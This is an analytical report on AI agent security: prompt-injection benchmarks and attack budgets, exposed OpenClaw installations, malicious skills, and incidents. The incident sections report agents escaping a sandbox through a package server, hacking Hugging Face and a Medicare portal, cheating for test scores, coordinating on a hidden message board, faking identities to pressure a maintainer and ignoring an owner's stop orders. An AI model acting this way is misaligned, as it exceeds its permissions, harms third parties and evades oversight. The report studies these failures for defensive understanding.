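To test an agent's resistance to prompt injection, testers give it an ordinary task, such as summarizing an inbox. They plant an instruction where the agent will read it, for example in one of the emails. The instruction serves an attacker's goal, such as forwarding a month of internal messages to an outside address. After the run, the testers check whether the agent carried out the instruction.

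The attack success rate reported in these experiments can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of ten scenarios and gets one success in each of two, the rate is 0.2% per attempt but 20% per scenario. Both figures are correct, but a rate means little without the attack budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker had.

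Testers also disagree about what counts as success. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defenses for prize money. A contestant's attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's original task. The paper's automated attacks only had to reach the attacker's goal, which is easier.

VentureBeat cites two results that can't be compared directly because Anthropic's test was much harder than OpenAI's. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, after testing it with known attacks on one part of the system. Anthropic reported that attacks on a Claude browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged, in a test that used 129 browser environments and an attacker that adapted to the model.

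### Why fixed attacks flatter a defense

The easiest test to run uses a fixed set of known attacks. Developers can train a model to resist those attacks and similar ones, which raises its score even if a new kind of attack would still work. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defense, sees which attempts fail and revises them.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attack. One model suggests an injection, the system under attack returns a probability score, and the first model uses the score to improve its next suggestion. The injection must work across many conversations that the attacker has never seen. Google makes these attacks as strong as it can because weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. SecurityBrief reports that when Google's researchers tested several defenses on Gemini in 2025, the basic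 defenses did well against simple attacks but worse against adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had mainly shown that the defenses stopped the attacks their developers had thought of.

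*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents for prize money on a platform run by the security firm Gray Swan. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly 3%. That rate counts every failed draft as an attempt, so it understates what a skilled attacker could do. Some of the attacks came directly from the user, including one that got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

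The organizers turned successful attacks into a benchmark for later models. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results on it because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The scores reflect progress against those attacks, but the benchmark could no longer show whether a new model was safer than the last.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a later competition, in which contestants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. Contestants also had to conceal the attack, so an agent's owner would probably miss a successful one.

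Gray Swan worked with British and American government institutes and several model developers to build a new benchmark based on this work. It chose attacks that had worked on many of the models in its competitions. Their success on models trained by different companies is evidence for the structural explanation. It also means attackers can develop an attack on one model and then use it on another.

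This benchmark shows how quickly a fixed test goes out of date. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, put attackers' chance of succeeding within 15 attempts at 2.0%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 put it at 4.8% for Opus 5. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from newer competitions. It had also changed the test conditions somewhat, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

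### Results for computer use, browsing and coding

The most detailed recent figures, from September, come from Gray Swan's tests of 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks. An attack succeeded if it caused serious harm, such as stolen data, destroyed files or an unwanted payment. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts and had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

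The results also depend on what the agent is doing:

| Activity | Model | Attack success | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.1% | Fixed set, 15 attempts |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.3% | Fixed set, 15 attempts |
| Other tool use | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.0% | Fixed set, 15 attempts |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario |
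| Browsing | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | Adaptive, 129 scenarios |

The first three rows come from the same test, so they can be compared with each other. The last two come from Anthropic's own tests, as reported by Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder respectively.

Computer use, in which the model looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, is clearly the weakest area. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts on that model in a restricted coding environment all failed. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. This is probably because an agent using a screen has to act on much of the text it sees there, such as buttons and forms, so it can't treat everything on the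 page as information only.

The very low figures should be read with some caution. Fable 5.1's overall result rests on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more or fewer would have changed it considerably. In about half of the coding runs, a filter for risky cybersecurity requests passed the work to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the coding figure partly measures that model. Anthropic found no sign that this affected the success rate. In browsing, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but that is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

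The comparison with other companies was probably unfair to Claude in one respect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have had such protections switched on.

Newer models have appeared since. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days after Anthropic's September figures. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing.

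### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep trying fails only if every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is about 10%, and an attacker needs nearly 700 attempts for an even chance.

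The published figures show how inaccurate the formula can be for real attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from the July benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
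| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row. The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak scenario and in none of the others, so the measured rate is about 10% instead of the 63% the formula predicts. An agent that resembles the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than either figure.

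Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that increase the owner's risk. An attacker who learns from each failure will be more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and a test that draws its attempts from a fixed collection doesn't measure this.

As Anthropic points out, an attacker can also send one email to a thousand inboxes. If the attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in each inbox, the email will succeed once on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But agents that run the same model tend to fail together, so most emails will work on none of them and an occasional one will work on a great many.

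### Whether better models will be enough

Recent results give strong grounds for optimism. On the September benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5, released in June, to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, released less than three months later. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that even the cheap model Haiku 5.5 has improved greatly.

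Attackers find one company's model much harder to deceive than its rivals' models. This large difference also fits the immaturity explanation, because vulnerability to prompt injection would vary less between companies if it were an unavoidable result of using language models.

However, a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to attacks. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as easy to attack as its predecessor GPT-5.5, with success rates of 20.0% and 20.8% within 15 attempts. Resistance seems to require specific training. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) generated many realistic attacks and trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's request. Google says this lowered the attack success rate without noticeably harming the model's ordinary work.

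A newer model can be less robust than the one before it. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is one minus the attack success rate, that rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks came directly through the chat but more when they came through tools and outside content. The second result matters more for agents because they read a lot of outside content.

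Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts. Digital Matters explains that a web page reaches the model marked as a tool result, while pasted text arrives as part of the user's message. The model must then work out from the wording alone which part is the request. This suggests that some of the recent improvement comes from models learning to distrust text labeled as coming from outside. That does not help when the label is missing or wrong, as it once was for messages between OpenClaw agents.

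Whether a low attack success rate is worrying depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If an agent receives one well-made hostile email a day, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 31%. A successful attack might only produce a misleading paragraph if the agent can do nothing but write summaries, but it could lead to stolen accounts if the agent has its owner's passwords and permission to send email. Most owners probably receive far fewer attacks of that quality, but a company with thousands of such agents could receive more.

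The laboratories don't claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has the best published results, but it writes that any agent able to read private data and act for its user "is exposed". It also warns that testing against fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it adds checks outside the model, which suggests that it doesn't trust the model to resist every attack.

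Personal agents also benefit unevenly from model improvements, because owners often choose the model themselves. In the July benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. An owner who switches from Opus 5 to Luna may therefore lose most of this protection, even if the security settings stay the same.

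## Scans of installations and skill markets

Owners decide who can connect to their agent and which skills to install. Researchers can observe some of these decisions from outside. They have counted the OpenClaw installations that strangers can reach over the internet and the malicious skills on public markets. News reports have widely repeated these counts, often without describing the methods.

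### How a scan finds an agent

OpenClaw's gateway listens on a network port and by default answers only programs on the same computer. If the owner opens it to the internet, anyone who tries that port gets a reply. Scanning companies try the port on many addresses and check whether the reply looks like OpenClaw, since other software can use the same port. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that a search for the title of OpenClaw's control page found 21,639 installations on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

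A reply to a scan shows that a stranger can reach the gateway, but not that they can use the agent. Most of the installations that Censys found still required an access token. Installations without one are in serious danger. MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January. They read the credentials for connected applications from a configuration file and gained full control of the container the agent ran in by typing requests into its chat window.

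Evidence of actual break-ins is weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity. That link doesn't show that the attacker got in through the agent, or even that the agent was running when the breach happened.

The counts can also be too high or too low. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses. The security vendor Penligent points out that one address can host several services and one service can move between addresses, so a scan that runs for days may count the same agent twice. Some apparent agents are probably decoys. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) is a daily log from a sensor that appears to pose as an OpenClaw gateway to record attacks, and visitors reached it under at least five names. But scans miss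 agents whose owners connect through a private tunnel and those reachable only from the home network.

### Where the totals came from

The figure of 40,000 comes from the first 24 hours of scanning described in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The company's count reached 135,000 later in February. Jeremy Turner, its vice president of threat intelligence, attributes the growth to new users. Some of it may instead have occurred because the scan had covered more of the internet by then.

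*Claw Chain* (2026), a May 15 post by the security company Cyera, lists about 65,000 installations found with the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 found with ZoomEye, a similar service. The often repeated total of 245,000 is the sum of these two figures, which Cyera itself doesn't add. The sum isn't a reliable count because both services scan the same internet and many installations are probably on both lists.

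CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used Censys data to count 63,070 live installations on March 31, and compared this with SecurityScorecard's earlier count of 135,000. The two figures come from different scanners, so the difference may not reflect a real halving of exposure.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
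| January 31 | Censys | Title of the control page | 21,639 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Own scan, first 24 hours | About 40,000 |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | Own scan, continued | 135,000 |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts | Censys data, software fingerprint | 63,070 |
| May 15 | Cyera | Shodan search | About 65,000 |
| May 15 | Cyera | ZoomEye search | About 180,000 |

The count from Censys data nearly tripled in two months. The two figures are not strictly comparable either, because the January search looked only for the software's two earlier names. But the project had taken its present name just days before, so leaving that name out probably doesn't explain the whole rise. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* reports a scan of 17,470 installations, of which only 8.8% used the new name.

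Some published totals are higher still. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a report of more than 500,000 exposed installations in late March, about eight times the Censys figure for the end of that month. A public "watchboard" described by fanweixiao lists 605,904 but doesn't explain its method. No later count with a clear method seems to be public, so it is unknown whether version 2.0, which blocks network installations without authentication, has reduced exposure.

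Still, open gateways are good evidence for the immaturity explanation. *ASTELD* attributes them to badly configured containers, cloud installations and the owners' choices. CyberDesserts found database services on thousands of the same machines, so some of these owners may be careless with other software too. A private tunnel gives people the remote access they reasonably want without opening the gateway to everyone, and it doesn't require a better model or limit what the agent can do.

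But closing the port protects only against people who connect directly. As CyberDesserts notes, the agent keeps all its permissions and its installed skills.

### The finance skill

Suwansathit and colleagues trace a malicious finance skill called "yahoofinance", which got the agent to recommend malware to its owner as a required helper program. The skill's instructions stated that stock data would not work without the helper, but the skill never provided any financial data. OpenClaw did not check a signature or fingerprint of the files when the owner installed the skill.

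The attacker kept the malware off ClawHub. Windows users got an encrypted archive from another site, and Mac users got a command that fetched a disguised script.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) analyzes a very similar "Yahoo Finance" skill from a different account. VirusTotal checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. None flagged the skill itself, but several flagged the Windows program it recommended, and 16 flagged the Mac one, which steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. An up-to-date antivirus program on the owner's computer might therefore have stopped the attack at the last step.

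OpenClaw's command filter could not have stopped the program because the agent ran no command, so the case does not show whether the filter is weak or strong. Even a perfect sandbox around the agent would have made no difference, since the owner ran the program outside it.

### How many skills were malicious

In early February, several companies scanned skills on ClawHub. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to The Hacker News (2026). Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first week of the month were malicious, SecurityBrief UK reports. VirusTotal had analyzed more than 3,016 skills by February 2 and wrote that "hundreds" had malicious characteristics. That group included skills that were insecure but not malicious, but VirusTotal also identified 314 skills from a single publisher, all of them malicious.

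These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. They also measure how often a few attackers uploaded skills rather than how many attackers there were. Of Koi's 341 skills, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another security team, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5, and that one account had published 677 of them. To upload a skill, a publisher needed only a text file and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified the publisher's identity. The attackers also inflated their skills' download counts and ratings, so it is hard to estimate how many people installed them.

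Academic surveys cover more skills but often count something else. *SkillProbe* (2026) summarizes a study of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability may be an honest author's mistake, so this percentage can't be compared with Koi's 12%. Results also depend heavily on the choice of sample. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examines 6,309 skills from two markets, scanned in July and August, and deliberately leaves out both the most popular skills and those that nobody installs. On one of the markets, the average publisher had 4.1 skills in the sample, so a few busy publishers could strongly affect the rates there.

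### Older markets, and what plain text changes

Package registries, where programmers share code, had similar problems long before agents existed. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier research. Attackers on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, gave malicious packages names similar to those of popular ones, or hid code that ran during installation. Some malicious Python packages remained available on copies of the registry after they were discovered. Browser-extension stores let in extensions that resembled ones they had already vetted. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill's behavior after its approval.

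This history suggests that ClawHub's first wave came from opening a market without controls, as the immaturity explanation holds. But attackers still use the older markets after many years, so maturity seems to reduce the problem without ending it. Jamieson O'Reilly draws a similar comparison with web browsers, whose security took decades to develop. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly expects agent security to improve greatly too, but says "there will always be a tradeoff between capability and risk."

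A scanner can look for the harmful code that a malicious package has to contain or fetch, but a skill can do its damage with a paragraph of bad advice. Attackers have always written convincing installation instructions, but when the instructions are in a skill, the model treats them as if they came from the owner and then repeats them to the owner, who trusts the assistant.

Harmless and harmful skills can also involve the same actions. Koc and colleagues report that a scanner from NVIDIA found signs of data leaving the computer in 1,196 skills that ClawHub rated clean and 996 that it rated suspicious. A skill that summarizes email and posts the result to a chat channel sends private data out, and so does a skill that steals email. The difference is whether the owner wants the data to go there, which a scanner can't always determine from the file. Banning every skill that sends private data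 out would also ban many that people find useful.

### Vetting since February

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in February. According to The Hacker News (2026), the registry approves skills that appear benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and rescans everything daily. The maintainers cautioned that scanning was not a complete solution.

By May 31, ClawHub offered 67,453 skills. Its automated review had rated 206 of them (0.3%) malicious and 37.8% suspicious, according to Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA. The drop from the 12% that Koi found is so large that the cleanup must have had some effect, especially since the number of malicious skills also fell while the registry grew. But the 12% and 0.3% figures measure different things. Koc and colleagues decline to estimate how many skills are malicious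 because the ratings come from AI models. People have confirmed that some of the skills are malicious, but the published data omit those judgments. Some of the 206 broke ClawHub's rules without attacking their users, such as a tool that openly advertised ways around websites' bot checks.

The review may also miss the skills that are hardest to detect, those with no malicious code. ClawHub uses VirusTotal's scan in reaching its verdict, so these skills are less likely to get the rating. For the same reason, the scan's flagging of 73% of the 206 skills doesn't show that it would catch most malicious skills.

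*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners with two human reviewers, who read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers wanted a person to examine more closely, and the worst flagged 22%. The reviewers were also concerned about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Their concerns were broader than malice. The sample represents only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates don't apply to the whole registry. Feedback from other users is unlikely to make up for the scanners' gaps, because in June 78% of the skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment.

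Known tricks still worked after months of scanning. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. Two of them, published in May, contained instructions for Mac users to complete a fake setup step, as the ClawHavoc skills had. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, more than many scanners will read. Another company had reported it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42's report. Unit 42 doesn't state how many skills it searched, so its findings don't show how often ClawHub's vetting fails.

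Better scanners can recognize the fake setup step and read oversized files. The other two skills are harder to deal with. One got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before anyone else. The other posed as a financial adviser and fetched a list of products from its publisher's server each time it ran. It then recommended those products through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list after the review, much as Alexa developers could change a skill after its approval.

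Checks on the owner's computer have similar limits. In June, VirusTotal (2026) described an add-on for agents that can block files outright, but only if they are exact copies of known malicious files. It never uploads text or scripts automatically, which protects the owner's privacy but makes a newly written lure easier to miss.

Koc and colleagues list digital signatures for skills as proposed but not yet implemented. A signature would show whether someone had altered a skill since its publisher signed it. If ClawHub also verified publishers' identities, attackers would find it harder to return under new names. But a signature doesn't show whether the instructions are deceptive, and it wouldn't have stopped the financial adviser skill, because the list on the server could change without any change to the signed files.

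## Incident reports

Incident reports describe agent failures that put real people's files and servers at risk. Their causes are harder to establish than those of failures in experiments, because nobody controlled the conditions. Asking whether a mature product with the same access would also have failed can help distinguish failures caused by a product's immaturity from those caused by its access.

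### A bug report that installed OpenClaw

Most published attacks on agents are researchers' demonstrations, but an attack on the coding assistant Cline in early 2026 had real victims. Cline's developers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report, and it then ran a Claude coding session that read the report's title.

Krebs on Security relays the security firm Grith's account of the attack. On January 28, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a performance complaint but included an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then exploited several more vulnerabilities to get a malicious package into an official Cline release. This put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

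Grith blames Cline for not checking whether titles were hostile. Such a check would have helped, but an attacker can reword a title until it passes. Preventing the agent from installing software would be more reliable, and the agent hardly needs that ability to sort bug reports. A hostile title could then do little more than get a report filed in the wrong place.

On Grith's account, the case mostly supports the immaturity explanation. A mature team would probably not have given the agent the access it had, and the later steps of the attack relied on flaws in Cline's release process. But the attacker got in through a weakness that language models share. Whether the agent obeyed the title depended on the model, so a mature product with the same access could have failed in the same way, though less often with a more resistant model.

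### Ordinary requests that went too far

The other incidents involved no attacker. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting her email in bulk. By her account, she had told it to "confirm before acting". Her messages ordering it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to halt the deletions.

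Yue's instruction was text for the model to follow, and the runtime apparently did nothing to enforce it. A mature product could have prevented most of the harm with ordinary software. The runtime could hold every bulk deletion until the owner approves it, keep deleted mail where the owner can restore it, and stop the agent when the owner sends a command from a phone. The owner would then lose little even if the model misread a request.

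Limiting an agent's access to its owner's data doesn't protect other people's systems. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in the trade magazine CSO, describes an OpenClaw agent asked to make a gym booking. The agent exploited a flaw in the gym's booking platform to manipulate the appointment queue. The summary doesn't name the gym or the agent's owner, so it is weak evidence by itself, but a much better documented case followed the same pattern.

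On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an internal one with internet access, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal.

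OpenAI described the breach in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read some internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence so far that the agent had reached personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

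The breach happened partly because the server had a vulnerability, which Services Australia later confirmed, and partly because the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which might have stopped it. Restricting which websites the agent could visit would not have helped much, because a portal of Medicare statistics is an obvious place to look for figures on medical spending. A runtime could forbid everything except opening ordinary pages, but this would also block a lot of legitimate research, because many public databases release figures only in response to a query.

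A mature product with the same access could therefore have failed too, unless its model had learned to stop when a website denied a request. Developers can train models to do this, so the breach doesn't show that the problem is permanent. But an agent that can use public websites can also misuse them, and better runtime code only partly solves that.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the most serious incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Most of the agents responsible used an unreleased research model, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol. They could run commands in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could also install software from an internal package server that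 was connected to the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on their tasks used previously unknown flaws in the package server to reach the internet and looked for the answers there. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

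Much of this effort was unnecessary because most of the agents already had the answer to their task. They believed that the test also checked how they had found it, but OpenAI's version of the test did not.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior mainly to four causes: they cheated to get higher scores, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised on the package server.

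OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the agents:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **July 5:** After the package server crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the known route, and the tests resumed two days later.
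- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, also say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

These failures were organizational, and they happened at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. Many of the agents' runs had also shared credentials for the package server, which is poor practice in any system. OpenAI says that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it didn't cover these tests. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's production runtime and standing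 instructions.

Both findings support the immaturity explanation, but they also favor OpenAI's products. The claim about monitoring concerns the system as it was in August, after its developers had learned what the agents had done. The 100-fold reduction combines the effects of the runtime and the standing instructions, so it doesn't show how much protection came from limits the model couldn't override.

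Other details fit the structural explanation better. The agents regained internet access on July 8, only a day after the tests resumed, by a route the July 5 fixes had left open. The package server, which the agents needed to install software, was also a permitted channel of the kind Lampson warned about. The agents used it both to get out of the environment and to exchange messages. OpenAI eventually removed the server from that environment.

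A message can also override a model's judgment without any outside attacker. One agent had concluded in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Then another agent, which had no right to authorize anything, posted "GO" on the message board, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. This failure was not inevitable, since some agents that read the same board refused to take part.

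The incident is relevant to ordinary use of personal agents, even though they rarely get hacking tasks, because a model can resort to hacking when its task has nothing to do with security. On May 8, during training, an OpenAI agent whose task was to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to break into the package server to reach them. The attempt failed.

A mature organization with the same agents would probably have prevented the harm to Hugging Face, because acting on any of the early warnings could have stopped the tests. It is less certain that such an organization could have kept the agents in the sandbox, because commercial sandboxes have flaws too. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes one.

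### Security tests that reached strangers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in late July during a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's finding that agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

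In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The AI Security Institute says no harm resulted.

Anthropic has reported four other incidents from cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude may have mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation, so the incidents are weak evidence of what it would do if it knew that the targets were real. A mature testing setup would have caught the configuration error.

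The British case is harder to explain this way, because the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. The agents may still have mistaken the project and its maintainer for part of the challenge. But nearly all the unauthorized actions came from one of the seven models tested, so a different model with the same access might have left the project alone.

Dunton notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells its model in the configuration that the institute tested, so the results don't show how often customers' agents would do the same. They also don't show that the missing filters would have prevented all of this behavior. A filter might recognize malicious code, but opening an account and writing to a maintainer are normal tasks for an agent, and whether they are acceptable depends on the purpose.

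Filters also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the records of the July attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked them because the records contained attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Owners of personal agents can do the same, and their agents then run without a provider's filter. The conditions of these tests are therefore less artificial than they look.

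### Limits of the case reports

Incident reports usually can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many comparable runs went well. The British test is an exception: agents took unauthorized actions in about 8% of runs. But that figure combines all seven models, and the rate for Mythos 5 alone was probably much higher. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no further incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of runs. Many of those runs probably gave the agent no opportunity to harm anyone, so dividing the incidents by the runs would make agents look safer than they are. For personal agents, even the total number of runs is unknown.

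The published cases are also a skewed sample. Laboratories keep transcripts and can search them months later, while the owner of a personal agent may never notice that it has leaked a password. This probably helps explain why so many documented cases come from leading laboratories and involve no attacker. The published cases are therefore not good evidence that hobby projects are safer or that attacks on agents are rare.

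Even the laboratories' disclosures are late and incomplete. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach internally by August 12 but didn't notify Services Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next day. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called the timing and method of disclosure inadequate in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. In mid-September OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two further cases that OpenAI rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed for months.

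Outsiders sometimes find incidents that a company's own review has not reported. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on US government websites in unexpected ways. The same day, the research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce found activity on other government sites too, but couldn't clearly trace it to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

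Most of those explaining these incidents have a stake in the explanation. OpenAI has customers who will be reassured that the Hugging Face agents ran without the usual safeguards. Grith, a security firm, has a commercial interest in the dangers of agents, and the AI Security Institute investigated a test it had set up itself.

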